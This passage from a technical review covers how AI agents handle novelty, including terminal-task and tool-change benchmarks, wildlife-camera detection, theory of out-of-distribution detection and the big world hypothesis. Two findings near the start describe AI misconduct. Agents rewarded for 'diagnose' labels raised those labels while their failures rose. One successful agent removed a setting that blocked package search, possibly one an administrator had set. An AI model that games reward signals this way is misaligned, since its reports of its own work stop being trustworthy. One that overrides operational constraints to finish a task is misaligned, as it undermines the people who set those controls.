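In the last row, the model had to label every command as executing, inspecting, diagnosing, revising or verifying. Adding this requirement to the paired model's prompt, without further training, raised its success on altered tasks from 29.5% to 32.6%. A model trained with the labels from the start reached 37.9%.

Rewarding particular labels was less successful. One of three schemes gave extra reward when the agent followed a failure with a "diagnose" or "revise" label and then tried new fixes. The share of runs with such a label soon after a failure rose from 31.5% to 88.2%, but the share of commands that failed rose from 17.0% to 41.2%, and success on altered tasks fell to 25.1%. The reward depended on the label and on observable features of the commands, not on whether the diagnosis was correct. The best of the three schemes reached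 38.8% success, less than a percentage point above training with labels alone.

The benefits of novelty training were much smaller on TB-Lite, a separate source of tasks. Success on its altered tasks was 2.7% after standard GRPO and 5.0% after paired novelty training. The larger Qwen3-14B improved from 2.9% to 5.5%. AGNI generated the novelties for both training and testing, so the kinds of change may have been similar even though the tasks were different. The results therefore don't show how well the training prepares an agent for changes that AGNI wouldn't generate.

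Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?*, separated the kinds of change more strictly. They trained Qwen2.5-7B to use a fixed set of tools, with none of the kinds of variation that would appear in the test. In the test, for example, a tool that had multiplied a value by 0.5 now multiplied it by 0.1, or a tool kept its familiar name but had a description that forbade its use. Agents trained by imitation and agents trained by reinforcement both did worse after such changes. Imitation left agents too dependent on familiar tool names, while reinforcement left them poor at recognising when a task had become impossible. Lv and colleagues report that adding errors and altered names to the imitation examples made the agents more robust.

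### One model in every role

GPT-5.5 performed every role in AGNI, solving the tasks, extracting the assumptions, inventing and building the changes, and judging the runs. It also had to solve each altered task at least once in eight attempts, which limits the difficulty of the test. An altered task would almost always pass this check if GPT-5.5 had a 50% chance of solving it on each attempt, but only about a third of the time if that chance were 5%. A task that GPT-5.5 could never solve would always be rejected, even if another model could solve it easily.

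This selection probably favours GPT-5.5, because it had solved every task in the test before the task was altered, which is not true of the other models. But each novelty also breaks an assumption from GPT-5.5's own runs, which biases the test against it, since another model might not have shared that assumption. The models' commands involved the changed part of the environment in 90.7% to 99.0% of runs, depending on the model and the collection, so the changes were relevant to all seven models. However, a model can use a folder or a tool without relying on the property that changed.

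GPT-5.5 had the highest success rate on the altered tasks in two of the three collections, but it was also the strongest model on the original tasks. It had the smallest adaptation gap only on Terminal-Bench 2, so any advantage from its role in AGNI was not enough to put it first on every measure. Repeating the procedure with a different model in that role would measure the bias directly.

The analysis of recognition and diagnosis depends more heavily on GPT-5.5, which labelled its own runs as well as its competitors'. The success rates don't have this problem, because scripts graded the results. GPT-5.5 also rated how plausibly the novelties could occur in practice, and gave 72% of them at least 4 out of 5.

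The grader also can't determine whether an agent should have adapted at all. The successful agent in the pip task removed a setting that blocked the package search. On a company's computer, an administrator might have added the same setting to keep out unapproved software. Somebody may also have made /workspace read-only to protect its contents. The researchers acknowledge that an agent can complete a task by violating operational constraints, so a smaller adaptation gap is not always evidence of better behaviour.

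### Changed tools and newer models

*MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) bases its changes on the history of real software instead of on an agent's assumptions. The researchers studied servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting language models to external tools. Developers had modified or removed 54.6% of the servers' original tools by the latest versions. Liu and colleagues had a language model make similar changes to 123 servers and tested 12 models on 201 tasks. Task performance fell by 13.7% for GPT-5.4 and 14.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Adding or modifying tools caused most of the decline, while removing redundant tools had little effect.

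These agents received up-to-date descriptions of their tools, so the test resembles AGNI's disclosed condition more than its hidden one. Current documentation evidently did not prevent the decline. But the agents had never used the earlier version, and some of the decline may have occurred because the new tools were harder to use.

AGNI's agents also start each altered task without having worked in the original environment. Molineaux and colleagues' definition of novelty doesn't require this experience, but without it the agent observes no change during the run, only a computer that differs from what its training prepared it for.

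*AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) tests newer models and changes the rules during a run. The agent faces a series of cases, such as security alerts, and chooses one of four responses of increasing strength. Each case is described by a set of numbers, and a hidden rule uses some of them to determine the best response. The agent can invent test cases to learn the rule. Partway through the run, without notice, the importance of one relevant number shifts to another, and the effect of a third reverses.

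On a scale where random choices score 0 and perfect choices score 100, Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 67.3, GPT-6 Sol 61.9, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 52.9 and GPT-6 Luna 35.1. The other four models scored between 8.1 and 37.7. Six of the eight had clearly learned something before the change, and they lost an average of 26.9 points immediately after it. By the last two groups of cases, all six had partly recovered but were still 6.9 to 19.2 points below their earlier level.

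A lack of exploration does not fully explain the agents' difficulty. When Wang and colleagues required a minimum number of test cases, the average number rose from 33.9 to 53.8, but the average score fell by 2.0 points. Leaving earlier cases and choices visible gave the agents evidence they did not have to seek out, and raised the average score by 9.4 points. Wang and colleagues suspect that the agents chose uninformative test cases, but did not measure this directly.

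Agents can discover that the rule has changed by repeating an old test case, and models that had learned the task were more likely to identify the change in episodes where they did this more. In 36.3% of the episodes that allowed a comparison, agents described the rule the same way before and after it changed. They were better at noticing that a new number mattered than that a familiar one now had the opposite effect. They missed only the reversed effect in 17.7% of episodes and only the new number in 4.1%.

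## Novelty over a lifetime in an unbounded environment

Almost every test described so far introduces one novelty and then ends. An agent that kept running would meet more novelties while still learning from the first, and nobody could list them in advance. It would have to learn without forgetting what it already knew, and even a low rate of false alarms would add up over millions of steps.

### Wildlife cameras in the Serengeti

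Cameras in the wild record many kinds of novelty that no experimenter introduced. *Integrated Novelty Detection Systems* (Tematelewo, 2024) presents Novel-SS, a benchmark that Tematelewo and five colleagues built from pictures taken by 225 motion-triggered cameras in Serengeti National Park. For each picture, a system has to report which species are present, how many animals of each, and what they are doing.

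The 120,343 training pictures are deliberately simple. Each one shows a single species out of ten, in daylight, with all the animals either standing or moving. The test pictures depart from this in five ways:

- a new species, such as a cheetah or an ostrich
- two or more known species together
- a new activity, either eating or resting
- some animals standing while others move
- new conditions, namely night, dawn or dusk, and artificial fog or snow

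A trial starts with 500 normal pictures. In the next 1,500, an unknown share are novel, and the system can request the correct labels for five pictures in each batch of ten. It then classifies 1,000 test pictures without further help.

The researchers' own system, DCA-SS, uses a neural network that scores each animal for every known species and activity. Unfamiliar animals tend to get low scores for all of them, and a separate measure responds to unusual imaging conditions. A classifier uses these signals to estimate the probability that a picture is normal or belongs to each of the five types. The system raises an alarm when a statistical test shows that the novelty scores of the latest 40 pictures are distributed differently from those of the first 300. It then requests labels for the pictures that look most novel. Before the final test, it retrains once with elastic weight consolidation,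 which limits forgetting by keeping the network's weights close to their old values.

The table compares F1 scores on novel test pictures for DCA-SS and for the same network left unchanged. F1 combines the share of a system's reports that are correct with the share of actual cases it reports, and a perfect score is 1. The scores measure recognition of activities in the two activity trials and of species in the others.

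| Novelty | Labels requested | AUROC | F1, unchanged network | F1, DCA-SS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New species | 720 | 0.83 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| Known species together | 735 | 0.96 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| New activities | 735 | 0.71 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Known activities together | 0 | 0.00 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| Dawn or dusk | 735 | 0.84 | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| Night | 740 | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Snow | 735 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
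| Fog | 745 | 0.56 | 0.77 | 0.78 |

Detection was usually quick. A system that requested labels from the first novel batch would receive 750 labels, so 720 labels imply an alarm after about 60 pictures. Adaptation was much weaker. At night, DCA-SS separated novel pictures from normal ones perfectly and received 740 labels, but its F1 rose by only 0.03. With new species, it failed completely on the rare ones, which count as much as common ones in the average. Giving rare species more weight during training did not fix this.

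DCA-SS improved most when known species appeared together, perhaps because it doesn't have to learn a new class in this case. It only has to stop treating all the animals in a picture as one species.

The alarm also never sounded when animals in the same picture were doing different things. The AUROC of 0.00 would mean that every novel picture scored below every normal one. A difference that large should have triggered the alarm, so the figure may just reflect that it never sounded. In a trial without novelty, DCA-SS raised a false alarm and requested 570 labels. After it retrained, its F1 for activities was 0.88, compared with 0.95 for the unchanged network. Tematelewo suggests using a few label requests to check an alarm before acting on it.

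Novel-SS is still far from an open-ended stream. Each trial contains one type of novelty and starts again from the original network, so nothing accumulates. The researchers would like a second version to combine several types of novelty and include unfamiliar camera sites. DCA-SS sorts every picture into six fixed categories, so it would have to put a seventh kind of picture into one of them. The researchers consider efficient learning from a continuous stream an open problem, since updating DCA-SS after every batch would have taken too many resources.

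### Learning new classes one after another

A camera system that keeps encountering new species faces a problem called class-incremental learning. It learns groups of classes, called tasks, one after another, and loses access to most of the old training data each time. It has to classify each new picture among all the classes, without a label showing which task the picture belongs to.

Kim, Xiao and colleagues (2023), in *Open-World Continual Learning*, prove that success requires two abilities and that the two together are enough. One is within-task prediction, which means choosing the right class once the task is known. The other is OOD detection for each task, which means recognising inputs that don't belong to it. The proof starts by splitting the probability of a class into two factors:

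P(class j of task k | x) = P(class j | task k, x) × P(task k | x).

For example, a system might learn to tell zebras from giraffes in its first task and baboons from buffalo in its second. When it sees a buffalo, it gives the second task a probability of 0.8 and "buffalo" a probability of 0.9 within that task, so the overall probability of "buffalo" is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. If it gives the second task only 0.3, "buffalo" falls to 0.27. The first task then gets 0.7, and if "zebra" gets 0.9 within it, the overall probability of "zebra" is 0.63. The system reports a zebra, although it can tell a buffalo from a baboon as well as before.

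Kim and colleagues measure error by the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right answer, which turns the product into a sum. In the first case, the errors are 0.11 for the class and 0.22 for the task, for a total of 0.33. Since neither error can be negative, the total is small if and only if both errors are small.

The task probability can come from OOD detectors. If the detector for task k gives a probability q_k that the picture belongs to its task, dividing each q_k by their sum gives the task probabilities. To allow for classes that the system has never learned, Kim and colleagues add a term for "none of these":

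u = Π(1 − q_k).

If both detectors give an ostrich a probability of 0.1, the version without u assigns each task 0.5 and must classify the ostrich as something familiar. With u = 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, the total is 1.01, so the probability of an unknown class is 0.81 / 1.01 ≈ 0.80.

Under the same formula, identifying the right task becomes harder over a long life because the number of tasks grows. If the right detector always gives 0.99 and each wrong one gives 0.01, the right task gets a probability of 0.99 when there are two tasks. With 100 tasks, the 99 small errors add up to 0.99, and the right task's probability falls to about 0.50. An agent that combines its detectors this way needs them to become more accurate as it learns more tasks.

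The theorem's assumptions can fail in a real environment. It requires that no input belong to two classes or two tasks, which excludes a picture of a zebra beside a giraffe. The result describes a model after training and doesn't explain how to train one without forgetting. It also assumes labelled examples of each new class. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that a system generally can't get the names of new classes without people, and that detection errors would carry over into learning. Finally, the theorem is about new classes, and there may be no new class to learn when a familiar key stops opening a familiar door.

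### When OOD detection is learnable

*Open-World Continual Learning* establishes that a successful system must have good out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, but doesn't show that training can produce it. *Learnability and Algorithm for Continual Learning* (2023) proves that class-incremental learning is learnable, but the proof has to assume that OOD detection is learnable. Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) prove in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* that OOD detection is not learnable in general.

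They consider a detector that trains only on normal examples. OOD detection is learnable over a set of possible situations if some algorithm gets ever closer to the best available detector as the examples increase, at a rate that holds for every situation in the set. If α is the share of novel cases that the detector will face, this requires

lowest overall error = (1 − α) × lowest error on normal cases + α × lowest error on novel cases.

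This condition can fail when normal and novel data overlap. For example, if normal readings are spread evenly from 0 to 10 and novel ones from 8 to 18, a detector that accepts everything makes no errors on normal readings, and one that rejects everything makes none on novel readings, so the right side is zero. But a fifth of each kind lies between 8 and 10, where no detector can tell them apart. The best detector accepts that range if 10% of readings are novel and rejects it if 90% are, and in both cases it is wrong 2% of the time.

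Some error is therefore unavoidable, but that alone wouldn't make the problem unlearnable, because a learner is judged against the best available detector. That detector depends on α and on where the novel readings lie, and normal examples contain no information about either, so adding more of them can't help.

It follows that no algorithm works for every possible situation. Removing the overlap isn't always enough. Fang and colleagues prove a second impossibility result, which applies to detectors that have limited flexibility and can accept infinitely many inputs. It requires that each input count as novel under at least one available detector. Roughly, novelty could lie in any gap between normal examples, and such detectors can't exclude every gap.

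OOD detection becomes learnable in more restricted settings:

- **Finitely many inputs.** If normal and novel data don't overlap, a large enough neural network can learn to separate them when the number of possible inputs is finite. For standard fully connected networks, this is also a necessary condition.
- **Finitely many normal environments.** If the inputs lie within a bounded range, learning is possible exactly when, for each normal environment, one detector is close to the best for the normal data and for every kind of novel data under consideration.
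- **A minimum distance.** If novel inputs always stay at least a certain distance from normal ones, a detector based on nearest neighbours can succeed, given a closed and bounded range of inputs and normal classes that are themselves learnable.

The first setting technically includes digital images, but there are more than 10⁴⁰⁰⁰ possible images of 42 by 42 pixels with 256 shades of grey. A guarantee that relies on this number being finite may need far more data than any agent could collect. The third setting is more realistic, but it requires knowing that the next novelty won't closely resemble something normal.

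Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) object in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* that such results are highly pessimistic, given that detection works reasonably well in practice. They distinguish uniform learnability, where one amount of data must be enough for every case, from non-uniform learnability, where the amount can vary by case. Several negative results become positive under the second definition. This brings the theory closer to practice, but an agent facing an unknown novelty may still be unable to tell whether it has enough data.

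The two theories are compatible. Kim and colleagues identify what a successful system must be able to do, and Fang and colleagues show that no training method can guarantee that ability against every novelty. Assuming that classes never overlap avoids the first impossibility result but not the second. Conformal thresholds don't contradict either result, because they limit only false alarms.

### Rare novelties and false alarms

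Even a very accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms if novelty is rare. Suppose that one step in 10,000 is novel, and that a detector catches 99% of novel steps and raises a false alarm on 1% of normal ones. In 10,000 steps, it raises on average about 100 false alarms and one correct one, so only about one alarm in 100 is correct. An agent that takes ten steps a second would get about 100 false alarms every 17 minutes.

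Because a novelty lasts, an agent can wait for more evidence before responding. The next table assumes that a novelty begins once in 10,000 steps and continues until the agent detects it, and that errors on different steps are independent. The agent responds only after a set number of alarms in a row. The delay includes the first novel step.

| Alarms in a row | False responses per 10,000 steps | Share of responses that are real | Delay if the detector catches 99% of novel steps | Delay if it catches 30% |
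|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1% | 1.0 steps | 3.3 steps |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 2.0 steps | 14.4 steps |
| 3 | 0.01 | 99% | 3.1 steps | 51.5 steps |

Waiting delays the response to an obvious novelty by two steps and removes almost all the false responses. If the novelty is subtle, the delay is about 48 steps, which may be longer than the agent can safely continue. Adding up evidence with CUSUM is less wasteful than starting again after every missed step, but it still trades a longer delay for fewer false responses.

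The benefit also shrinks if false alarms come in clusters, as they might when a robot looks at an unfamiliar wall for several seconds. If the overall rate stays at 1% but each false alarm has a 50% chance of being followed by another, three in a row occur about 12 times in 10,000 steps, and only about 7% of responses are to real novelties.

Tematelewo studied this trade-off in networks of rain gauges, where a false alarm can send a technician on an unnecessary trip. A gauge blocked by dust reports zero, which is also the most common correct reading, so a single day provides little evidence. Tematelewo calls the blockages anomalies, but they last until someone clears them. In tests on Kenyan data with simulated pairs of blocked gauges among working ones, the network's existing method took an average of 45 days to detect the fault when up to 20% of its alarms were allowed to be false, and 70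 days when the limit was 10%. A new method that works out jointly which gauges are faulty took 47 days under limits of 20%, 10% and 5%, so combining evidence from several sensors can reduce the wait.

Over a long life, the harm from a false alarm depends on how the agent responds. A pause wastes a little time, but retraining can damage correct knowledge, as happened in the Novel-SS trial without novelty. An agent could therefore use a lower threshold for requesting a label than for changing its model.

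### A world larger than the agent

These calculations treat novelty as an interruption of normal life. According to Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton's big world hypothesis, an agent should expect to keep meeting things it isn't prepared for. In the version that Amii (2023), a Canadian AI institute, published with a talk by Javed, the world in many problems is orders of magnitude larger than the agent, and the agent can't represent the best possible policy. The claim doesn't cover every problem, since some, such as the cart and pole, are simple enough for a close-to-optimal policy.

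In Sequoia Capital's interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton argues that the world must be far more complex than any one agent because it contains many others. An agent therefore has to rely on rough approximations. The most useful ones fit the part of the world where the agent is now, and it has to revise them when it moves to another part.

Suppose a camera system that can store only ten species at a time moves among five reserves, each with ten species of its own. If it learns one reserve's species and then stops learning, it recognises a fifth of the 50 species. If it relearns after each move, it can recognise nearly everything around it after a period of adjustment, but it forgets the previous reserve's species. When it returns there, those species are unfamiliar and it has to learn them again. They are not a world novelty by Boult and colleagues' definition, because the system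 has encountered them before.

*On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that more computing power also lets an agent sense the world in finer detail, which gives it more to model. This argument is consistent with the hypothesis and replies to the objection that agents might catch up with the world as computers become more powerful.

Another objection is that developers could prepare an agent in simulation, as some makers of self-driving cars do. Javed replies that engineers have to build the simulator and correct it whenever it differs from reality, so the agent depends on people to discover what is missing. Sutton adds that something unexpected will still happen on the road. Neither rejects simulation altogether, and Javed wants agents to learn their own models of the world and correct them from experience.

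The platonic representation hypothesis of Huh and colleagues (2024) poses a deeper challenge. It holds that different AI models are converging on a shared representation of reality. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* suggests that, if this were true, training in a wide enough range of simulated worlds would probably teach an agent the rules behind the real one, and the agent could then cope there without further learning. This would be a reason to research better preparation, whereas the first hypothesis is a reason to research agents that keep learning.

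The interviewer also pointed out that language models already adapt to what they read during a conversation. Sutton dismissed this because their weights never change. But GPT-5.5 completed most of the tasks in altered terminal environments, which suggests that he understates what a model can do with fixed weights. Those runs were short, though, and an agent would need some way to carry what it learned into the next one. Sutton and Javed also have a commercial interest in the question, because they founded a company to build agents that learn continually.

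### Novelty that an agent can learn from

An endless supply of surprises is useful to an agent only if it can learn from them. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, make this a formal requirement. They call a system open-ended, from the point of view of a particular observer, if the things it produces are both novel and learnable. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's expected error in predicting item T after seeing the first t items. The system is novel if, for every t and every later item T, there is an even later item T′ with

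ℓ(t, T′) > ℓ(t, T).

It is learnable if, for every item T and all t < t′ < T,

ℓ(t′, T) < ℓ(t, T).

Novelty here means growing unpredictability, not a broken assumption. Suppose an observer stops learning on day 10, and its prediction error is 1 on day 20 and 2 on day 30. That increase is an example of novelty. If another observer keeps learning until day 20 and has an error of only 1.2 on day 30, the difference between the two observers' errors that day is an example of learnability.

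Either property can occur without the other. An observer watching television static can at first learn how often each shade appears, but after that the static doesn't become harder to predict. If someone keeps switching to channels chosen at random, each can be a surprise, but earlier channels don't help to predict the next. Only a system with both properties keeps giving the observer something to learn. A lifetime novelty bonus rewards unfamiliarity whether or not the agent can learn from it.

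Whether a series is novel and learnable depends on the observer's abilities as much as on the system producing it. Hughes and colleagues describe a series of aircraft designs that a mouse can't understand, a student of engineering can learn from, and an advanced alien already knows. The observer's memory also matters. Someone reading ever more complex encyclopedia articles will eventually forget the early ones, and a reader who has forgotten what a derivative is will find the chain rule harder. A longer history then stops improving that reader's predictions, so the series is no longer learnable for them.

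This is in tension with the big world hypothesis. If the world always exceeds an agent's capacity, the agent will eventually forget things that later events depend on, and the world will no longer be open-ended for it. Hughes and colleagues' answer for humanity is to compress knowledge into a form small enough for collective memory to hold. An agent might do the same by replacing many separate observations with a general rule. Whether it can do so indefinitely depends on how much of the world follows such rules, which is also where the big world and platonic hypotheses differ.

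The definition is also very strict, because every additional item has to improve every later prediction. A single uninformative day would make a system unlearnable. The definition also assumes an observer who only watches, while an agent's own actions affect what it sees next. Hughes and colleagues also allow for open-endedness over a limited period. Their example is AdA, an agent that trains on billions of variations of simulated tasks. After about a month of training, its behaviour shows little further novelty because the variety of its tasks and the size of its network are limited.

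### Difficulty for an agent that keeps learning

A formula such as regret could rate the difficulty of each novelty when it arrives, so a difficulty scale doesn't need a complete list of novelties. Changes in the agent between novelties are a greater obstacle. In Hughes and colleagues' notation, an agent's error on event T depends on t, the amount it has already seen, and learnability means that the error falls as t grows. A single number for the event couldn't reflect this dependence on t.

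An agent's experience can change the order of difficulty among novelties, as well as how difficult each one is. For a camera system trained in daylight, night pictures may be harder than pictures taken in fog. After a month at a site where most animals appear at night, the fog pictures may be harder. If the system's capacity is limited and it then spends a year in daylight, the original order could return.

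One response is to hold the agent fixed, as researchers do when they reset it after every trial. The resulting scale is valid for that agent's first encounter with a novelty, but not for its second, or for a first encounter after years of other experience. PID and BID avoid the problem by using an ideal player that never changes, so they can't measure a real learner's progress.

Some limits do remain fixed for a given set of sensors. In the example of overlapping readings, if 10% of readings were novel and an agent had to judge each one separately, it would be wrong 2% of the time even if it knew both distributions and the share of novel cases. Experience can't reduce the error below that level. An agent's initial error above that level and how quickly it improves depend on what it has learned and still remembers.
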